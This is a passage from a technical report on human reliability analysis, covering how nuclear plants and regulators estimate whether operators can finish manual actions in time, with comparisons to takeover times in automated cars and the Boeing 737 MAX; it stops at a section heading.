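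The best-documented value of σ comes from simulator runs. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), a human reliability analysis method, reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory fitted exponential, Weibull, lognormal and truncated normal distributions to completion times from EPRI's experiments in control-room simulators. The lognormal fitted best, with a σ of 0.28.

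That value lets an analyst build a distribution from one estimate. If the estimate represents a typical crew, it is the median. If it is deliberately long, so that only 5% of crews would exceed it, the analyst divides it by 1.585 to get the median. For example, a 95th-percentile estimate of 35 minutes implies a median of about 22 minutes.

The four crews in the earlier simulator study who stopped their reactor coolant pumps had times with a σ of about 0.27. This is close to the laboratory's value, but four crews are too few to confirm it. All these times come from control rooms. The NRC allows analysts to use 0.28 for work elsewhere in the plant but warns that the result may be too optimistic, because times there may vary more. At a ratio of 2, raising σ from 0.28 to 0.4 makes lateness six times as likely. Most of the manual actions that plants rely on in fires take place outside the control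 room.

The laboratory's later work separates two reasons why times vary. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) starts with how times differ between crews doing the same simulated task. It then adjusts the distribution for conditions such as poor equipment or a difficult environment, using research on how much each condition affects the time. This is a sensible way to estimate times for actions that nobody has timed, but each adjustment adds uncertainty.

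The laboratory also consulted specialists from the NRC and industry in a two-and-a-half-hour online workshop, which Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) describe in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*. The workshop covered good practices, limitations and lessons from estimating the two times. Unlike the 2004 panel, these experts gave no numerical estimates, so the workshop could improve guidance on choosing σ but could not supply a value for fires or for work outside the control room.

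### HCR/ORE and the time for diagnosis

EPRI used the lognormal formula in the human cognitive reliability/operator reliability experiments (HCR/ORE) method. The experiments timed crews responding to simulated accidents. In NUREG-1921, EPRI and NRC include HCR/ORE among their methods for detailed analysis of actions during fires.

HCR/ORE treats execution time as fixed. The analyst subtracts it from the time available and applies the lognormal distribution only to the time for diagnosis and decision:

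P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln((Tavail − Texe) / median Tcog) / σ)

For the leaking tank, 50 minutes are available and the valve work takes 12, which leaves 38 minutes for a diagnosis that typically takes 8. With σ at 0.4, the probability that the crew decides too late is about 0.00005. When the whole 20-minute response was allowed to vary, the same σ gave a probability of 0.01, about 200 times as high.

The main reason for the difference is that the HCR/ORE calculation assumes the operator takes no more than 12 minutes to reach and close the valve. Such a limit is a fair approximation for pressing a button in the control room, but it is less suitable for a walk through a dark building, where a locked door can use up much of the spare time. The analyst can compensate by subtracting a slow operator's time instead. If that is 24 minutes, 26 minutes remain for diagnosis and the probability rises to about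 0.002.

A probability of 0.00005 means that one crew in 20,000 would finish too late, and nobody has timed nearly that many crews on a single simulated accident. A few dozen crews can show where the middle of the distribution lies, but the calculation extends the curve well beyond the slowest of them. If σ is 0.7 instead of 0.4, the probability for the tank rises more than 250-fold, from 0.00005 to 0.013. Very low results from HCR/ORE are therefore good evidence that lateness is unlikely, but their exact values are poorly supported.

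The formula also assumes that every crew eventually reaches the right decision, unlike the four crews that never started the positive displacement pump. EPRI's approach therefore adds decision trees for eight causes of error, such as a misread instrument or a missed step in a procedure, and separately estimates the probability of mistakes in carrying out the action.

### Combining lateness with other errors

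IDHEAS-ECA calculates the probability of finishing too late and the probability of other errors separately, then combines them. The NRC developed the method for a wide range of situations, partly because the agency's commissioners had asked for a single method or for guidance on which method to use when. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) had already included an analysis of time uncertainty in a related method for control-room crews.

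In IDHEAS-ECA, Pc is the probability that people fail because of an error even though they have enough time. They might miss the cue, misunderstand it, make the wrong decision, carry out the action wrongly or fail to coordinate with another team. The analyst gives each relevant failure a base probability and raises it for conditions such as distraction or poor lighting. Pt is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The action succeeds only if the people involved avoid both failures, so:

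HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

If Pc is 0.02 and Pt is 0.03, for example, the HEP is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.05.

To calculate Pt, the analyst describes both times with distributions, because the time available is uncertain too. For every possible length of the time available, the calculation multiplies the probability of that length by the probability that the crew needs longer, then adds up the results:

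Pt = ∫ [1 − Freqd(t)] favail(t) dt

In this formula, Freqd(t) is the probability that the crew finishes within t minutes, and favail(t) is the probability density of the time available. The integral runs from zero to infinity.

Suppose the fuse-pulling job has a median of 9 minutes and a σ of 0.4, and the time available is equally likely to be 15 or 25 minutes. The probability of being late is about 0.10 with 15 minutes and 0.005 with 25. Pt is the average of these two probabilities, about 0.05. An analyst who instead used the average time available, 20 minutes, would get 0.02, which is too low because the short window adds much more risk than the long one removes.

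The NRC accepts a single value for the time available when an analyst cannot estimate a range, but warns that using one makes Pt too low. Its software does not accept a single value for the time required. Where crews fall into two groups, such as experienced and inexperienced staff, one smooth curve may be misleading, so analysts can enter five points of the distribution instead.

The time required includes the time the plant needs to respond. If operators have to bring the pressure below a certain value by opening a valve, the cooldown that follows usually takes much longer than opening the valve. The analyst has to define the window so that this response time is counted only once. In the Byron simulations, the latest successful start already allowed for the cooldown, so adding the cooldown to the time required would count it twice.

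### Why the short end of the window matters

If both times are lognormal, the integral reduces to a formula much like the earlier one:

Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(median Tavail / median Treqd) / √(σavail² + σreqd²))

In an NRC example, the time required has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24, and the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. The values of σ are about 0.11 and 0.09, respectively, and Pt is about 0.003. The NRC then repeats the calculation with other distributions for the time available.

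| How the analyst treats the time available | Pt |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.0001 |
| Lognormal | 0.003 |
| Gamma | 0.003 |
| Normal | 0.006 |
| Weibull | 0.025 |

The highest result is almost 200 times the lowest, although the typical window is 30 minutes in every row and all four curves have the same 95th percentile of 35 minutes. The curves differ at the short end, where the 5th percentile is 25.7 minutes for the lognormal curve but 22.8 minutes for the Weibull curve. A crew is late when the window is unusually short or the work unusually slow, so this difference affects the result far more than the shape of the curves near 35 minutes.

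The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required but has too little information to recommend one for the time available. For the latter, it suggests starting with a lognormal and trying other distributions. A more direct approach is to estimate how short the time available could plausibly be, because with only a median and an upper estimate, the short end of the curve, which matters most, depends on the choice of distribution.

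The σ of 0.11 for the time required is also small. If the analyst used the laboratory's value of 0.28 and kept the lognormal window, Pt would be about 0.08. In this example, underestimating the differences between crews could matter more than choosing the wrong type of curve.

### Sixty seconds to leave a room

*Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions* (Franklin, Grasso and Levine, 2022) applies IDHEAS-ECA to workers at a hypothetical nuclear fuel plant. Toxic, corrosive uranium hexafluoride escapes near a worker, who has to reach safety within 60 seconds. In the confined-space case, the worker is alone in a small room, 3 meters from the door. The worker has to notice the white cloud, recognize the danger, abandon the job and press a button that opens the door in about 2 seconds.

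Nobody timed workers doing this. The three analysts each estimated a shortest and a longest time, and the study used the lowest and highest of these figures, 10 and 52 seconds. It treated them as roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution. The mean is 31 seconds. The analysts divided the range of 42 seconds by 4 to get a standard deviation of 10.5 seconds, which gives:

Pt = 1 − Φ((60 − 31) / 10.5) = 0.003

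Dividing by 4 is a mistake, because the 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution are 3.29 standard deviations apart. The correct standard deviation is 12.8 seconds, which raises Pt to about 0.012. The normal distribution also leaves out the long tail of slow responses. A lognormal distribution with the same two percentiles gives a Pt of about 0.027, nine times the published figure.

Neither change has much effect on the HEP, because Pc alone is 0.197 and the published HEP is 0.199. Correcting the standard deviation raises the HEP to 0.206, and using the lognormal distribution raises it to 0.218. Most of the risk comes from the worker's decision. The study assumed that the unfinished job could leave the plant in an unsafe condition, and it assigned a probability of 0.14 to the conflict between finishing the job and fleeing. Without that conflict, the published HEP would fall to 0.037.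 Training workers to abandon the job and leave immediately would therefore reduce the risk in this room more than moving the door closer.

Franklin and colleagues also considered a large room and an outdoor storage yard, where time matters much more.

| | Confined space | Large room | Outdoor yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the exit | 3 m | 30 m | 30 m |
| Estimated time required | 10–52 s | 18–82 s | 20–92 s |
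| Pt | 0.003 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Pc | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| **HEP** | **0.20** | **0.39** | **0.53** |

When Franklin and colleagues used each analyst's time estimates separately, Pt for the yard ranged from 0.04 to 0.84. The formula was the same each time, so the range came from the estimates, and an exact calculation does not make up for the lack of measurements. Timing a few workers as they crossed the yard and lifted the heavy pin that secures the gate would probably narrow this range more than any improvement to the statistics.

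The last two cases also show how an analyst can estimate the chance of success instead of rejecting an action as infeasible. In both, the longest estimated time exceeds 60 seconds, so an analyst who followed NUREG-1921's advice to use the slowest crew's time would judge the escape infeasible and set its HEP to 1.0. With IDHEAS-ECA, the worker in the yard has a 47% chance of success. The two HEPs differ by only a factor of about two in a risk model, and both mean poor odds for someone deciding whether to rely on the escape.

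### Counting the same delay twice

The probability of finishing too late (Pt) can be added to the probability of error (Pc) only if no failure is counted in both. The definitions in IDHEAS-ECA are meant to prevent double counting. Analysts estimate Pt assuming that people work at a normal pace without complications, and Pc assuming that they have enough time. The NRC counts time pressure only in Pc, as a condition that makes errors more likely.

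Real timing data do not separate Pt from Pc cleanly. A crew in a simulator may hurry, make a mistake and spend three minutes correcting it. Those three minutes are part of its completion time, so they widen the distribution used to calculate Pt. If the analyst also raises Pc for time pressure and for the same mistake, the HEP includes part of their effect twice. Analysts could reduce the overlap by recording why each slow crew was slow, which a list of completion times does not show.

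The evacuation study has a small overlap of this kind, because it defines failure to carry out the escape as not leaving within the time available, which Pt also measures. The effect on the result is negligible because that failure has a probability of only 0.0003. It is harder to separate a slow decision from a wrong one. The time estimates cover a worker who takes 15 seconds to decide, but spending those 15 seconds finishing the job is an error that belongs in Pc.

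Time pressure has a larger effect. In the confined space, it adds about 0.015 to the probability of a wrong decision, five times the published Pt. An analyst who counted this contribution in Pt instead could change which problem appeared more urgent.

Credit for correcting mistakes can make the HEP too low. The data behind the base probabilities come from people who checked their own work or had colleagues check it. The NRC therefore warns that further credit for recovery may count the same checking twice. It allows such credit only if people would notice the mistake early enough to correct it in time.

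### When the two times are linked

The integral for Pt assumes that the time available and the time required are independent, but in a fire they may not be. A fast fire can damage equipment early, leaving less time for the action, and also fill the operator's route with smoke, so that the action takes longer.

For two lognormal times, an analyst can include this link by adding a term for the correlation ρ between their logarithms:

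Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(median Tavail / median Treqd) / √(σavail² + σreqd² − 2ρσavailσreqd))

In the NRC's example with medians of 30 and 20 minutes, a correlation of −0.5 raises Pt from about 0.003 to about 0.01. The −0.5 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for fires. If one severe condition causes most of the correlation, analysts can avoid guessing ρ by modeling severe and mild fires as separate cases, each with its own window and time required.

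Successive actions by the same crew are also linked. Studies cited by the NRC found that some crews move through a response more efficiently than others, which leaves them more time for later actions. The NRC tells analysts to allow for this when they estimate the time available for a later action.

Suppose a crew has 40 minutes for two tasks in a row, each with a median of 10 minutes and a σ of 0.4. If the crew's speed on one task is unrelated to its speed on the other, a slow first task is often followed by a quicker second one, and the probability of running over 40 minutes is about 0.01. If a crew that is slow on the first task is equally slow on the second, the probability is about 0.04. Real crews probably fall between these two cases.

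### Criticism and revision

In *Comments on RIL-2020-02*, the risk consultant John Stetkar (2020) criticized an earlier version of IDHEAS-ECA, which was finalized two years later. He objected that the guidance steered analysts toward a normal distribution for the time required, although a few crews often take much longer than the rest. The software did not offer a lognormal distribution.

Other comments concerned what the two times should include. The draft had no instruction to subtract the delay before the cue, which could make the estimated time available far too long for actions late in an accident. It also had no warning to include the time the plant needs to reach the required condition after the operators act. Stetkar had seen many analyses that counted time only until someone opened a valve or started a pump.

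The 2022 version corrects all these points. It recommends the lognormal distribution for the time required, subtracts the delay and includes the plant's response. It also calls for the times of the fastest crews as well as the slowest, as Stetkar had suggested, and lists the time needed for coordination between separate teams.

One remaining disagreement is about when to assess uncertainty. Stetkar argued that analysts should do so from the start, because they may otherwise miss the events that matter most. The final version still says that they should do so "at least for the significant HEPs". Limiting the assessment to those HEPs saves work, but an analyst who uses a fixed time available when deciding which HEPs are significant may overlook an important action, because the fixed value makes Pt too low.

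Stetkar also called the lack of uncertainty ranges for the numbers behind Pc a fundamental deficiency. The final version still gives single values and leaves the ranges to future work. Radziszewski and Sakurahara observe in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors* (2026) that the method's guidance on uncertainty deals mostly with Pt. They tested a way to estimate ranges for Pc, using a simplified model and invented data that resemble the NRC's collection.

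In Radziszewski and Sakurahara's three test cases, the 95th percentile of the error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. They found the ratio could reach 5 to 10 where fewer than three data points supported a condition. Highly automated reactors are likely to have many conditions with so few data points, since most existing data come from conventional plants. These ratios are preliminary, and the researchers are now applying the approach to the full model and the real data.

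In the confined-space case, if the probability of 0.14 for the worker's conflicting goals were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the HEP could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.36. Replacing the study's normal distribution with a lognormal one moved the HEP by only 0.02, even though it multiplied Pt by nine.

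## Options when people do not have enough time

If operators cannot finish an action in time, or would finish with too little time to spare, the plant can change its equipment, staffing or procedures. It can also replace the operator action with a fire barrier or an automatic system. US rules partly determine when it must do so.

### Changing the timeline

Suppose the alarm in the invented leaking-tank case sounds at minute 45 of the 60-minute window. Operators then have 15 minutes for an action that takes 20: 8 to diagnose the leak, 10 to fetch the key and walk to the valve, and 2 to close it. The table shows how much time different changes might save, using invented figures.

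| Change | Part of the timeline it affects | Time available (minutes) | Time required (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15 | 20 |
| The alarm sounds at minute 10 | Delay | 50 | 20 |
| The alarm identifies the leaking pipe | Cognition time | 15 | 15 |
| The key hangs beside the valve | Execution time | 15 | 17 |
| A new door shortens the route | Execution time | 15 | 16 |
| An extra operator sets out during the diagnosis | Cognition and execution overlap | 15 | 12 |
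| The tank is twice as large | Window and delay | 30 | 20 |
| A fire barrier protects the pipe | The leak never starts | | |
| A valve closes automatically | No operator has to act | | |

The clearer alarm, the key and the door each save a few minutes, but none alone makes the action feasible. Together they cut the time required to 8 minutes, which gives a time margin of 88%.

Sending an extra operator early saves 8 minutes, but only if someone is free to go. The NRC tells plants, in its guidance on crediting manual actions, to assume the smallest crew their licenses allow. If the action needs more people, the time required has to include the time to call them in.

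The larger tank takes 120 minutes to empty at the same leak rate. If the alarm still sounds when a quarter of the tank's capacity is left, it sounds at minute 90 and the operators have 30 minutes. But if the plant leaves the alarm set to the same volume of water as before, it sounds at minute 105 and they still have only 15. Passive cooling, in which water flows to the reactor by gravity or natural circulation, can also slow an accident.

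Moving the alarm setting is probably the cheapest change in the table, and it adds the most time. But an alarm set close to the normal water level may also sound during routine changes in level, and operators may learn to ignore it.

### Minimum times for operator actions

Designers must choose between operators and automatic equipment before there is a control room where they can time operators. The American Nuclear Society standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), provides time tests for deciding whether an operator may start or adjust a safety system. If the action fails the tests, the plant needs automatic protection or a different design.

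According to the GlobalSpec catalog's summary of the 1994 edition, the times are the minimums a design must allow operators before the safety analysis can count on them. If the minimum for an action were 20 minutes and an accident left only 15, the designer could not rely on the operators, even if every crew in a simulator finished in 8 minutes. Meeting the minimum also does not show that a particular crew is fast enough, because the standard's times are not meant as a basis for actual response times in procedures or training.

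A fixed minimum time is easy to apply, but its reliability depends on the evidence behind it. In 1995 the NRC's staff proposed endorsing the 1994 edition of the ANS standard to settle a long-standing question about which operator actions plants should automate. The agency's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards opposed this because it could not review the standard's technical basis, according to the committee's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17, "Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions"* (2000). The NRC later warned that ANS had validated the times on analog controls, so they may be wrong for digital ones, but it still accepts the standard's method of breaking a task into parts.

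The current edition is ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), reaffirmed in 2024. The title no longer includes "design", and the scope now includes validating and tracking the times for manual actions.

### Replacing automatic actions with operators

Some plants have done the opposite and relied on operators to do what automatic equipment was supposed to do. This practice had recently become more common when the NRC issued *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), which describes two cases in which plants changed what they expected of operators.

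In November 1995, a test at Prairie Island in Minnesota showed that an emergency intake line, meant to supply the plant with cooling water after an earthquake, could not deliver as much as the design required. The licensee decided that operators would shut off the water to nonessential equipment. To give them time, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would keep supplying water for at least an hour. This assumption lengthened the calculated time window without any change to the plant. The NRC concluded that the licensee should have sought approval first, and took enforcement action.

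At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, operators had to help switch the emergency pumps to recirculated water before a storage tank ran low. Some valves moved automatically, but the crew also had to perform more than ten actions after the low-level alarm. In March 1996 the plant gave operators less time by changing the procedure, assuming they would have 11.3 minutes after a small pipe break.

The NRC found too little evidence that crews could finish in time in the worst case, in which an automatic valve failed to close. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crew trials left out the extra steps it would require. The plant had also made no allowance for mistakes.

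The notice quotes earlier NRC guidance that "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection." The NRC expected few such substitutions to be acceptable, and then only until the plant repaired the automatic function. The notice also cites the 1984 ANS standard, which allows a plant to rely on an operator only if one wrong manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements.

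When the NRC reviews a proposed manual action, it considers most of the factors that analysts check when assessing responses to fires, such as routes, training and indications. It also considers how long operators would need to recover from a credible mistake and how much the action matters to the plant's risk. *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions* (Higgins and O'Hara, 2000) proposes risk-based guidance for such reviews.

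A plant can add some manual steps without prior approval. The NRC raised no objection when one plant added manual steps to its post-accident sampling system, because the system had no direct role in controlling the accident.

### Manual backup for digital protection systems

Operators may also be needed when a digital protection system fails. Redundant trains may run the same software, so one hidden defect could stop all of them from acting. Under the policy in the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a plant must show that it can prevent or cope with such a failure, or that the failure contributes little to risk. Otherwise, it must have a backup that the same defect is unlikely to disable. The backup may be automatic or manual, as long as it works in time.

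A manual backup would be useless if the defect also disabled the operators' screens and switches. The policy therefore calls for separate displays and controls in the control room for the most important safety functions, unless the plant can offer something equally safe. The NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2012) cites a 1971 engineering standard that already required that operators be able to start each protective action by hand.

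Operators who back up an automatic system must first notice that it has not acted, which adds to the delay or the cognition time. However, the NRC considers software failures in these systems unlikely enough that plants may use best estimates, which usually lengthen the calculated time available.

To judge whether the operators have enough time, the NRC uses guidance from 2016 with four stages:

- The plant analyzes both times, breaking the action into steps, and justifies the margin between them.
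- People who did not do the analysis check it, for example with walk-throughs or a partial simulator.
- Crews perform the action in a full simulator. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available.
- The plant keeps monitoring whether operators can still perform the action.

An existing plant has to test all its crews in the third stage. The NRC accepts a test of a single crew for a fire demonstration, which is much weaker evidence, although a simulator can reproduce a software failure more easily than it can reproduce a smoky corridor.

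The guidance sets a 30-minute threshold for spare time, which is the time available minus the time the action takes. If the spare time is less than 30 minutes, the NRC reviews the action more closely and the plant has to check its estimate with at least two methods. An action that operators must complete within 30 minutes always falls below the threshold. An action that takes 50 minutes when 75 are available also falls below it, because only 25 minutes are left.

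An earlier proposal used cutoffs of 30 and 15 minutes without clearly specifying the starting point. In January 2008 comments in the NRC's files, a reviewer asked "from what?" and whether the time ran from the event or from its detection. Another commenter objected that an earlier NRC draft about digital systems allowed time for operators to recognize the need for an action but not to carry it out.

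The 2016 guidance sets no standard percentage for the margin. One acceptable choice is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. If the slowest error to correct in the tank case were going to the wrong valve, and correcting it took 12 minutes, the plant would need 32 minutes for the 20-minute action. The factor of 2 from the 2004 expert panel would require 40 minutes. The 32-minute figure is based on a specific error, but it allows time to recover from only one.

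If crews cannot meet the criteria, the plant must change its approach, and the NRC advises it to consider automation. The guidance does not set a time cutoff below which an action must be automatic.

### Fire barriers and people

In 2005 the NRC proposed a rule that would have let plants use manual actions instead of fire barriers or separation, but it withdrew the proposal a year later. The NRC considered manual actions, when combined with fire detectors and automatic suppression, comparable to a one-hour barrier or 20 feet of clear space, which also require detectors and suppression. It rated a three-hour barrier higher. The NRC cited its inspections and the exemptions it had already granted as evidence that properly analyzed actions could work.

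The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) had opposed an earlier version of the criteria, published in November 2003. It called sending a worker through smoke, heat and possible radiation "a suicide mission". It also complained that the criteria did not specify how many operators a plant needed or how to train them, and it wanted every operator to complete the actions on time before the NRC approved those actions. The 2005 version required training, periodic demonstrations and enough operators on site at all times, but it called for a demonstration by one established crew rather than by every operator.

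In *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on Fire Protection Program* (2005), the advocacy group NIRS questioned whether people and barriers are comparable at all. Laboratories test barriers in a furnace against a standard temperature curve, and NIRS argued that no equivalent test exists for people. It also pointed out that a barrier protects cables from the moment a fire starts, while an operator can respond only after someone has detected the fire or noticed its effects. In the Browns Ferry fire, operators could have lost much of their control over the reactor within 15 minutes.

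NIRS was right about where the timeline starts, because in the proposed rule, as later in NUREG-1852, it began only when the fire was detected. Its case for fire barriers is weaker, because it also reported that a barrier system rated for one hour had just failed a furnace test after 15 minutes, and one rated for three hours had failed after 54 minutes. Still, a furnace test can expose a weak barrier before a fire, while a demonstration without smoke or danger tests an operator much less completely.

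NIRS also quoted an NRC employee who wrote of a "large jump in risk". The employee was describing what happens when a crew abandons the control room. Many manual actions take place while the crew is still there, so the quotation does not show that the proposed actions would have raised the risk as much.

A better-supported objection was that the rule did not limit the number of manual actions. NIRS reported that the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina relied on more than 100 manual actions that the NRC had not approved. If a fire required ten independent actions, each with a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18%. A single fire would require only some of a plant's actions, so the total does not by itself show how likely a safe shutdown is.

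After withdrawing the rule, the NRC moved closer to its critics' position. In its replies to comments on the 2007 criteria, it wrote that the commissioners had agreed that protection for redundant trains in the same area should rely on passive features. It acknowledged that manual actions had helped shut down Browns Ferry, but did not count them as a defined layer of fire protection. Plants could still request exemptions, so the NRC continued to review manual actions case by case, as NIRS had wanted.

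Germany's rules appear stricter. NIRS reproduced emails from March 2004 in which NRC staff compared the German fire code for nuclear plants with their own. They found that the German code permitted few alternatives to physical separation and did not mention manual actions among them. One employee thought the wording would "inhibit, if not preclude" such actions. NIRS reported this as a ban, which is a stronger claim than the employee made.

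### The costs of automation

An automatic system can respond within seconds, without anyone having to travel to the equipment. The NRC's *Item B-17* includes a 1982 estimate of what plants would gain by automating more operator actions. The NRC assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early part of an accident and once in 1,000 later. On these figures, automation helps most when there is little time.

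The NRC estimated that automating half of the early operator actions and a fifth of the later ones would cost the industry and the agency a total of $72 million. The automation would reduce the public's total radiation dose by 7,800 man-rem, at a cost of about $9,000 per man-rem.

The calculation seems to understate the benefit. It starts with the risk from operator error, then multiplies it by the share of emergency actions that operators perform, 10% early and 50% later. But the risk from operator error already excludes actions that operators do not perform. Without this multiplication, the benefit would be about 38,000 man-rem and the cost about $1,900 per man-rem. The NRC warned that its result could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. It closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because plants had since improved their training, simulators and procedures.

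The estimate also counted only the times when automatic equipment would fail to act. It left out spurious actuation, in which the equipment acts when it shouldn't, and which the NRC treats as an event that can start an accident. Bleed and feed, for example, requires opening a relief valve that lets out the reactor's coolant. Suppose a plant needed bleed and feed once in 10,000 years, but an automatic system opened the valve by mistake once in 500 years. The plant would lose coolant needlessly 20 times for every time the system was needed. Requiring several sensors to agree reduces false openings, but it can prevent the valve from opening when sensors fail in a real accident.

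Digital systems can also fail in ways that older equipment could not. An upgrade may connect functions that used to run on separate equipment, or make them share a network or power supply. The NRC considers most of these systems too complex to test fully, so a plant cannot rule out hidden defects.

The NRC warns that operators who mainly watch the equipment in highly automated plants may have too little to do, become inattentive, and respond late or not at all.

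Automating a function also gives operators less practice at taking over. If a plant needs the function once in ten years and it fails once in 10,000 demands, operators have to step in once in 100,000 years. Almost no crew would ever have done so outside a simulator. At Salem, the simulator could not reproduce the valve failure that left operators with the least time.

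## Drivers, pilots and traders who back up automation

Nuclear operators who back up an automatic system usually have minutes or hours to act, while drivers, pilots and traders may have only seconds. Regulators and investigators in these fields have published much of the timing data needed to compare the time available with the time required, but they did not use the nuclear timeline, so any time margin given for their cases is not their own finding.

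| Case | Cue | Time available | Time required | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that keeps its lane automatically | A warning to take over | Usually at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself | About 3 seconds on average, but more than 20 for some drivers | The car slows to a stop |
| Boeing 737 MAX with a false sensor reading | The nose drops while other alarms sound | No fixed limit, but the nose-down push returns 5 seconds after each correction | Assumed to be 4 seconds; more than 10 for one test pilot | The aircraft stays trimmed nose-down |
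| US stock futures in May 2010 | Prices fall sharply | Seconds, once the fall feeds on itself | Not measured | The exchange's computer pauses trading for 5 seconds |
| Knight Capital in August 2012 | Unwanted positions build up | Depends on how large a loss the firm can accept | About 45 minutes, without a procedure for stopping | The orders continue |

### Ten seconds to take over a car

An automated lane keeping system steers a car and controls its speed on roads such as motorways, while the driver attends to something else. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for approving these systems. When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, a warning to the driver to take over. The warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds, and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime.

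If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it slows down and stops. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the warning starts before beginning the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

The 10 seconds therefore end when the car starts braking to a stop, rather than when it crashes. The amendments summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, raised the maximum speed from 60 km/h to 130 km/h (81 mph). At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 meters in 10 seconds and then needs at least another 9 seconds to stop, so the driver has about 19 seconds before the car is stationary. At 60 km/h, the total is about 14 seconds.

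*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation. With 10 seconds available, that gives a time margin of about 270%, well above the 100% that the NRC's expert panel wanted for manual actions in fires.

That average gives little information about slow drivers because it was calculated from group averages, which ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Many experiments also included a hazard just ahead of the car, which encourages people to hurry.

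In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. Takeover times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for drivers busy with one, which gives margins of about 120% and 65%. If the busy drivers' times were lognormally distributed with that median and a σ of 0.4, about one in ten would need more than 10 seconds. The σ is only illustrative, and some of the slowest drivers may have taken their time because nothing was urgent. But a real transition demand may not seem urgent either, since the car is still driving normally when the alert sounds.

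UNECE tries to shorten the driver's response time by requiring the car to switch off, as soon as the warning starts, any built-in display the driver is using for something other than driving. This removes a distraction and gives the driver another cue, but it has no effect on a phone the driver is holding.

#### Holding the wheel and regaining control

Takeover time usually ends when the driver first steers, brakes or switches off the automation, but driving well again takes longer. In a 2014 simulator study, *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before their steering within the lane became stable.

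An analyst who counted execution time until the steering was stable would conclude that 10 seconds is far too short. That criterion would be too strict for a straight, empty road, where a driver who weaves slightly is in little danger. It would be more reasonable if the driver had to change lanes in heavy traffic immediately after taking over. The time required therefore depends on what the driver has to do next.

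Regulation No. 157 partly accounts for this difference. When a driver responds to the warning by taking hold of the wheel, the system may hand over control only if it also detects that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze. A camera can show whether the driver is looking at the road, but not whether they have noticed a truck in the next lane.

Unlike a nuclear operator who reaches a valve too late, a driver who responds late can still take over while the car is braking. The main danger is then a stationary car on a fast road. A risk model would need separate probabilities for a late driver response, a failed stopping manoeuvre and another vehicle hitting the stopped car, so setting the driver's HEP to 1.0 would not by itself imply a crash.

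On June 24, 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The rules also include a shared method for validating such vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Negotiators were still amending the fallback requirements of the regulation, number 185, shortly before its adoption (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Because these cars have no driver on board, takeover time no longer matters, and safety depends on how well the car's own fallback works.

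### An assumed response in the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s with an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep. A high reading from either of two sensors could trigger MCAS. On both flights, the left sensor read far too high.

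Boeing had considered during certification what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and counteract it with the normal controls. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the control column and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorized. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

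The NTSB did not express "immediate" in seconds, but the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did in its September 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. According to the committee, federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds, but one Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. One slow response does not show how pilots' times vary, but in the nuclear method, a trial that took more than twice the assumed time would be a reason to test more crews before relying on the assumption.

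#### What the simulator left out

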